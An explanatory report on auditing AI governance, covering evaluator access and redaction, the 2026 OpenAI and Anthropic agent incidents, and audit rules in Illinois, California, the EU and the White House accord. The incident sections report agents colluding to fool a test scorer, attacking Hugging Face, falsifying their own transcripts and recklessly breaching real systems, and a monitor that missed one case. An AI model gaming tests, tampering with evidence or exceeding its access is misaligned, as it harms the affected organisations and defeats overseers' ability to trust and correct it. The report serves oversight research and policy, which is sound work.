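One way to examine a company is to bring evaluators to its records. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company had recently signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If evaluators work only on the company's machines, sensitive files don't have to leave its network.

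Another option is to restrict who sees what. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it means fewer colleagues can spot a mistake in the work.

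Companies can also redact evaluators' reports. The earlier of two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any passage, but it made no redactions. For the later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also had extensive private data. They agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which they thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

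Deeper access can leave the public with less evidence to check. The later review came out alongside METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Under the agreed terms, METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore have to trust the evaluators about what the redacted evidence shows.

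Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. This would let someone with authority over the company read all the evidence, but it would not help the lender.

The fourth way is to use technology that lets the developer and the evaluator keep their secrets from each other. An evaluator may want to hide its test questions, because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the protection of both sides "mutual privacy". In principle, the developer could load a model into a sealed computing environment, the evaluator could load the questions, and only the results would come out. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing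 and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments.

A simpler tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the model's file. If anyone changes even one of the model's weights, the code changes. By comparing fingerprints, an auditor can confirm that the company released the same model the auditor tested, without holding the weights. A match would not prove that the company kept the same safeguards around the model. Neither technique can show whether a manager ignored a warning, so the auditor still needs documents and interviews to find that out.

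### From access to evidence

Important AI companies have now promised outsiders access to their operations, and the remaining problem is how to make the results useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access only gives an evaluator the chance to gather evidence. Access does not show readers which records the evaluator examined, who selected them, or what result would have led to a different conclusion. An evaluator could work in the company's office for months and still publish an opinion that nobody outside could check.

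Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating AI evaluations as experiments and asking what the evaluators measured and what claims this supports. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and the model never tries to leave its test environment. The company may claim that the model is safe in ordinary use, but the evaluators have measured only its behaviour in tests. Their results are weaker evidence for the company's claim if the model can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that such a model could behave well in evaluations and differently afterwards. It argues that evaluators therefore need "white-box" access, which lets them study the inside of a model as well as its answers.

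Even white-box access would not settle what counts as safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant would say that the auditor lacks suitable criteria. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, but the criticism carries more weight because Cotra does this kind of work at METR.

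This objection applies more to some audits than to others. An auditor needs no new science to check whether a developer followed its own approval process, or whether a test environment was connected to the internet. The science matters much more if the auditor wants to conclude that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For conclusions like that, it makes sense to publish the evidence and let other researchers argue about it, which is difficult when the company redacts most of it.

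### Six days inside OpenAI

A series of disclosures in the summer of 2026 revealed that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations during testing (Taylor, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). OpenAI brought in outsiders to study its incident while the company was still investigating it. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about their methods and what they could not establish.

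In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs were unintentionally impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

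Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened next. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, about which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh question, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July.

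OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not use them to judge how typical the attackers were. METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also received the contents of the board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

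The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project stage. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

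METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined to help the group cheat. Some volunteered for experiments that would gather information for the others but were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

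About 7% of the transcripts contained false records, because AI agents had found a way to make it look as though they had taken one action when they had taken another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this method. They saw no sign of more ambitious tampering but could not rule it out, since successful tampering might leave no trace. Auditors are used to the possibility that managers will alter documents, but in this case the AI agents under investigation had altered some of the evidence.

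The amount of evidence created another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If each were only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript:

1,300 × 50 hours = 65,000 hours

That is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators instead gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR takes no payment from companies for such work, but it accepted free OpenAI credits to run these agents and estimates it used about $400,000 worth.

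Sol was a problematic assistant because about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on it. The other 95% or so ran on the research prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated and which the investigators could not question. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a lot of data out of an early chart and reported differences that did not exist between two datasets. It also tended to take the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

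METR tried to verify Sol's work with spot checks, as an auditor would check a specialist's, but often had to defer to it. The investigators could confirm that the agents had communicated on a large scale by comparing the board's contents with the transcripts, which are separate records. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on Sol's selection and summaries, so it deserves less confidence.

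OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Its redactions included some details of how it had trained the prototype, and it limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell what they would have written if OpenAI had been required to give them access.

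The investigation left out most of what a governance auditor would want to know, including OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's plans to prevent another. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A governance auditor would have asked when managers learned of this and what they did about it.

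OpenAI answered some of these questions itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's efforts to learn why its safeguards failed, and says the company brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, according to Fortune (2026).

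The inquiry is hard to place on the AAL scale. The investigators read raw records that outsiders rarely see, but they relied on OpenAI's statement that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they did not examine the company as a whole.

### Anthropic investigates itself

Anthropic published a long assessment of its own incidents in September 2026. In four cases, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the assessment did not cover a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test.

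As the developer, Anthropic could run experiments on the models involved, which METR could not do with OpenAI's prototype. In July, Anthropic had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. To test this explanation, its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from chosen points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also withdrew its earlier explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

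An outsider could not have reached this conclusion from the transcripts alone, because it depended on rerunning the model. The assessment also contains admissions that a company has little reason to invent. Testing before release had not warned Anthropic of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. The researchers could not find a single root cause.

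Anthropic says that its models never tried to conceal evidence and that the incidents are not a new kind of misbehaviour. These reassuring claims need more scrutiny because the company chose the tests behind them, judged the results and has a commercial interest in the answers.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows why an outside examiner can help even before starting work. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Only while collecting records to share with METR did it notice that it had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the company found no other case of similar severity. The second search was far more thorough, but it relied on a Claude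 model to look for misconduct by other Claude models, much as Sol had analysed an attack in which it had taken part.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation of all four incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, and employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR can also examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could look for a wider pattern. That was out of scope at OpenAI.

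### Auditors who stay all year

Outside investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong and leave within days or weeks. An internal audit function could keep examining a developer between those visits. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier company might create one. Like the bank's internal audit, it would answer to the board, and its auditors would, in principle, have unrestricted access to the company's information. They could read policies, organisation charts, incident records, system logs and code, and interview employees.

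A frontier AI company could staff its internal audit entirely with employees, outsource the work, or appoint an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement. The internal head could have employees handle the most sensitive material and give outsiders access to the rest, while the outsiders would add skills and credibility. The paper suggests limiting the risk of leaks with tiered access, time limits, and "clean rooms" where auditors can work with sensitive records under controlled conditions.

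Audits would also have to keep up with changes at the company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. They also consider quarterly, rapid and continuous audits, which would be more current but take more time from developers and safety teams. A company could check its slower-changing controls once a year and examine others whenever it prepared a new model. It could also audit models, the systems around them and governance together, since examining one might reveal a weakness in another.

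At OpenAI, an internal auditor could have tested before July whether supposedly isolated agents could communicate. If the auditor had learned about the unauthorised message boards in May, the board of directors could have heard about them then. This would have required auditors who understood the technology and managers who did not obstruct them. Gomez and colleagues note earlier research that doubts whether internal auditors can stay independent in a fast-moving company controlled by its founders. They analyse the design of an internal audit function but do not test one, so their paper offers no evidence of how many problems such auditors would find.

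Internal audits could not replace an outside report, because the public would rarely see their findings, but they could make outsiders' work much more productive. METR's investigators spent part of their six days at OpenAI finding out how the company had assembled its data. If internal auditors had already tested the records and listed the gaps, the investigators could have checked a sample of that work and spent more time on the incident.

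## Which companies must have their AI governance audited?

Few companies are legally required to submit their AI governance to an outside audit. The most direct requirement is in Illinois, where the largest frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The EU will require an outside body to assess certain high-risk AI systems, but most providers of high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves. Six American companies have also promised the White House to use external auditors or evaluators, but face no stated penalty if they don't.

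None of the rules in this table would have required the lender in the earlier examples to hire an auditor. It hired one because its board wanted to know whether staff followed the policy.

| Rule | Who is covered | What an outsider examines | How often | Who receives the results | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (binding; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the act's main section, including the developer's own safety framework | Every year | The developer; redacted copy to the state and the public | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
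| California's SB 53 (binding) | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing, unless the developer chooses | No set interval | The public sees the developer's own disclosures | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of some biometric systems and of AI in some regulated products | For biometric systems, quality management and technical documentation | Before sale, after substantial changes and in periodic audits | The provider; authorities on request | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
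| EU code of practice (voluntary means of meeting binding duties) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards | For each new model, with exceptions | The European Commission's AI Office | The same maximum fine, for breaching the Act itself |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Whether controls operate as intended | Not stated | A committee of the board | Nothing stated |

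### A yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Lawmakers borrowed much of it from California and New York, but neither state requires a similar audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

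The act applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Only a "large" frontier developer needs an audit. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first qualifies after the audits begin has 90 days before the duty applies.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's section on its "frontier AI framework", a document the developer must write, publish and follow. In it, the developer explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk, and how it reviews the evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The developer must also describe how it protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and uses third parties to assess risks.

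All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which is narrowly defined. The model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. An auditor could therefore give a developer a favourable report even if its models discriminated against job applicants or leaked customers' data.

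Within those limits, the Illinois audit examines governance more closely than most outside assessments of frontier developers so far. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough authority to do so. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, so the audit could extend to unreleased models such as the prototype in OpenAI's July incident.

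The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also disclose the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, which would help readers judge how thorough the audit was.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but they could conflict with the act's requirement that audits be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. Auditors normally keep working papers so that another auditor can check how they reached their conclusions, which would be difficult if they were not allowed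 to take notes.

### A yardstick that the developer writes

The Illinois legislature chose the subjects a framework must cover but left the developer to set most of the limits. Suppose one developer promises to shut down any internal model that sends messages outside its test environment, and another promises to "take appropriate measures". An auditor could easily show that the first developer had broken its promise, but it would be much harder to show that the second had, even though its policy is weaker.

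A yearly audit could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. The act limits this somewhat by requiring a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A good auditor could also object that "appropriate measures" doesn't describe an approach. But the act doesn't give the auditor a minimum standard of safety to apply, or specify whether the conclusion must give reasonable or limited assurance.

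The first auditors may also have little history to examine. Under Illinois law, the duty to have a framework and the duty to be audited both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who started that month could judge the design of the controls but would have almost no period of required compliance to test. Developers that already publish frameworks under California law will have older records, which the auditor could request.

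The developer has 30 days after it receives the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some, but it doesn't explain how. The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

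A developer that skips the audit or fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum first penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. An unfavourable report brings no penalty by itself, but it would give the attorney general evidence of a violation. Customers and investors could also read it, and their reaction may cost the company more than the penalty.

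### Disclosure without an audit in California

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it, and must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in those assessments, but if none did, a developer could comply by saying so.

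An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent third parties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 still had a section on independent audits in August 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the final law had none. Partly for this reason, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) gives the law its lower rating of "vague" for accountability. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who do such audits.

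Without an audit duty, the state needs other ways to find out whether companies keep their commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will rest on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, accepts that the law holds developers to their own commitments, but objects that commitments do little if nobody regularly checks that developers keep them.

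Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, takes a more favourable view. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know which detailed rules would work. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

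Some of this verification needs no access to the company. If a developer promises in its framework to run new tests on every substantially changed model, but its disclosure for version 4 describes tests of version 3, an official could find the contradiction by comparing the two public documents. Incident reports, which developers must file within 15 days in California, could show that a safeguard failed soon after the company had described it as effective. But if a manager kept a worrying test result out of every disclosure, the documents would agree with each other, and somebody would have to look at the company's records or hear from an employee to discover the omission.

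Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that early decisions about how much detail frameworks must contain will shape how the state manages risk for years. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including California's emergency services office, Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives them relevant experience, but it also matters when weighing the report's support for the state's approach.

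### Europe's outside bodies

The *EU AI Act* requires the provider of a high-risk system to show, through a "conformity assessment", that the system meets requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In some cases, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, called a "notified body", does the assessment. In most others, the provider assesses the system itself, signs a declaration that it meets the requirements and keeps the documents for the authorities.

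The Act lists eight sensitive fields in which AI systems may count as high-risk. For seven of them, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit, the provider assesses itself. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose between assessing themselves and going to a notified body if they have fully applied official European standards. If they haven't, or no such standards exist, they must go to a notified body. When police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

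A second group is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The provider follows the product's existing procedure and adds the AI requirements to it. A manufacturer that already needs an outside assessor for a device will therefore need one for its AI too, while a manufacturer of a lower-risk product may not.

A notified body that assesses a biometric system examines the system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management. It may examine the data and run its own tests, but it can ask for access to the model only after exhausting other reasonable means. After the assessment, it periodically audits the provider to check that it still follows its quality management system. The certificate lasts up to four years, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

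This is closer to a governance audit than a single test of the model, but it applies to the provider of a particular system. A company with other AI systems would not need to show the notified body how it manages them.

An amendment in force since July gives companies more time to meet the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight sensitive fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

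If the lender offered loans in the EU, its loan-scoring model would be high-risk because it estimates whether people are creditworthy. Yet whoever built the model could assess it without an outsider. In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers explain that they limited the role of certifiers at first because most certifiers' experience was in product safety. That concern is reasonable, since an unqualified assessor could give a bad model undeserved credibility, but a lack of competent assessors doesn't make self-assessment reliable. The European Commission can later extend the notified bodies' role to the other seven fields.

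### External evaluators under the EU's code

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those that chatbots and agents run on. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of a model if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of Illinois's, so it can cover models that the American state laws leave out. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared such laws in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that governments increasingly agree on the broad approach but still disagree on definitions and scope.

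Developers can show they meet these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act some other way.

Signatories to the code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

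After releasing a model, signatories should give independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including some with fewer safeguards. The developer includes the evaluators' reports in its own report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. If a developer breaches the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

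The code's external evaluators mainly examine the model. They might discover that it can help someone plan a cyberattack, but they aren't generally required to check whether the executive who approved the release had read their report. An auditor in Illinois would have reason to check this. The two sets of rules therefore complement each other, and a developer active in both places will need both an evaluator and an auditor.

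### Four layers and a moral duty

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

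Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team ensures that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
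3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The structure resembles the three lines model, with an outsider and a board committee added. It differs in the second layer, where the same team both checks the controls and ensures that problems get fixed. A developer could split these tasks between a compliance team and internal auditors, though the accord doesn't call for this.

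The external layer is also looser than an audit under the Illinois act. Signatories may choose an "auditor or evaluator", so one company could have its whole approval process examined while another had a single safeguard tested. Neither company would have to meet a deadline or repeat the work each year. The accord has the outsider report to the board committee but doesn't mention a published report, so the customers and members of the public whom the four layers are supposed to reassure may never see the findings.

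Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord's text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will later turn the measures into law.

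Critics objected to the accord's lack of penalties and the freedom it gives companies. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports safety advocates' complaint that a moral duty is different from an enforceable one. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) relays criticism of the industry's "self-policing". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, points out that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Adding a fine would not solve this problem, because a company could satisfy the accord with a very narrow assessment.

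On the day of the signing, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at the company could see the danger, but none of them could overrule the executives. An independent board committee might have acted on the warnings if it had heard them directly, but probably not if it had received only the executives' summary.

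The accord may still change behaviour, since a company that broke a promise signed next to the president would face some embarrassment. Anthropic announced expanded access for METR within weeks, but the two had already worked together, so the accord may not have been the cause. A signatory could also make its promise enforceable by writing it into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then penalise the company for failing to bring in the outsider, which the White House cannot do under the accord.

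In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

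### Proposals in Congress

The US Congress has not passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

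An evaluator who can delay a release has much more influence than one who only writes a report, but needs enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this staffing problem about a plan that OpenAI proposed in June. The plan would require CAISI, a federal centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few evaluators, the requirement would delay releases without ensuring that the models were evaluated.

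OpenAI's plan also assumed that private assessors would do part of the work. The institute questions whether the country needs a new industry to examine about five companies, when a government team might do it faster. A private market makes more sense if lawmakers later extend audits to the thousands of businesses that use AI in sensitive decisions.

Illinois can let developers follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules include independent audits with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law that relied on company disclosures would not qualify, so developers would still need the audits Illinois requires unless Congress overrode state law. According to Transformer, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

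### A company that only uses AI

The lender trains no frontier model and signed no accord. If it did business in the EU, it would have duties as a user of high-risk AI, such as assigning competent people to oversee the loan-scoring model, keeping its logs and assessing its effects on borrowers' rights. If it had built the model, it would also have the provider's duties. It would not need an outside auditor for this model in either case. The unlisted tool that its recruiter used to rank job applicants could also be high-risk, in which case the lender would be in breach of some of these duties simply because nobody knew the tool was there.

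Narrower laws, such as New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's rules for the largest online platforms, do require outside checks on particular uses. Regulators can also compel an examination in individual cases. In Britain, the ICO can order a data protection audit, and the financial regulators can require a firm to commission a report from an outside expert. A company could receive such an order after a serious incident, when its records may be hardest to reconstruct.

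So at most ordinary companies, the board or customers will be the ones demanding an audit. These companies may also have a right to audit someone else. If the lender's supplier processes borrowers' data on the lender's behalf, UK data protection law requires their contract to allow audits by the lender or an auditor it appoints. This right concerns how the supplier handles personal data, so the lender would have to negotiate separately for access to records about the agent's accuracy or changes such as the Friday evening update.

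The lender has no such contract with the frontier developer whose model the agent uses. But if that developer falls under the Illinois act, the lender will be able to read a redacted audit report on it, probably starting in 2028 or 2029. The most useful parts should be the assessment of internal controls and the list of what the auditor reviewed. The report won't cover how often the model misquotes an interest rate, so the lender will still have to test that itself.

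## Who may audit, who pays, and how is independence protected?

Almost anyone can sell an audit of AI governance today, and the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. From 2029, only registered auditors may do some of these audits in California, but their clients will still choose and pay them. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this arrangement can make audits unreliable even when the auditors are competent.

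### Four kinds of supplier

The White House accord sets no qualifications for outsiders who examine its signatories, and the lender's board was also free to hire anyone it liked. It could have hired an accounting firm such as KPMG or Baker Tilly. Accountants have long-established rules on evidence and independence, and a licence they can lose, but they may need specialists to test a model. Certification bodies such as BSI have experience judging management systems against a published standard.

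Specialist AI auditors are newer. A 2021 New York City law requiring audits of automated hiring tools created much of their business, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The committee's staff name Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl as examples. Non-profit evaluators such as METR know frontier models well but concentrate on the companies that build them. METR doesn't charge developers, though it has accepted OpenAI credits.

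The UK government counted 524 firms in Britain's AI assurance market in 2024, with about £1.01 billion of value added. The sector employs an estimated 12,500 people, so the average firm has about 24 people in this work and adds £1.9 million. A company looking for an independent auditor has far fewer firms to choose from, because the government defines "assurance" loosely and third-party firms are a fairly small part of the count. The government thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

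### What the British market lacks

The UK roadmap of September 2025 identifies four barriers to a trustworthy market. The first is quality, which is hard for buyers to judge. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but none are issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

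Skills are also scarce. An auditor may need to know machine learning, law and the client's industry. Few courses teach all three, so firms train their own staff. Research for the roadmap by the Alan Turing Institute found that governance auditors need more leadership and strategic skill, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex systems. A firm that is good at one kind of audit may therefore be poor at the other.

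The remaining barriers are auditors' limited access to information and the difficulty of developing new testing methods. Clients withhold records because they fear exposing trade secrets, want to ship the product, or don't realise how risky their system is. Some have never organised the records an auditor would ask for. New methods need money and the cooperation of developers, and investors have little market incentive to pay for them.

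The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a process might lead people to think there was a consensus on method when there wasn't, and there were too few standards for accrediting firms.

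The government planned to convene a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information each type of audit requires. A professional register might follow, possibly starting with auditors. The government also set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round in spring 2026.

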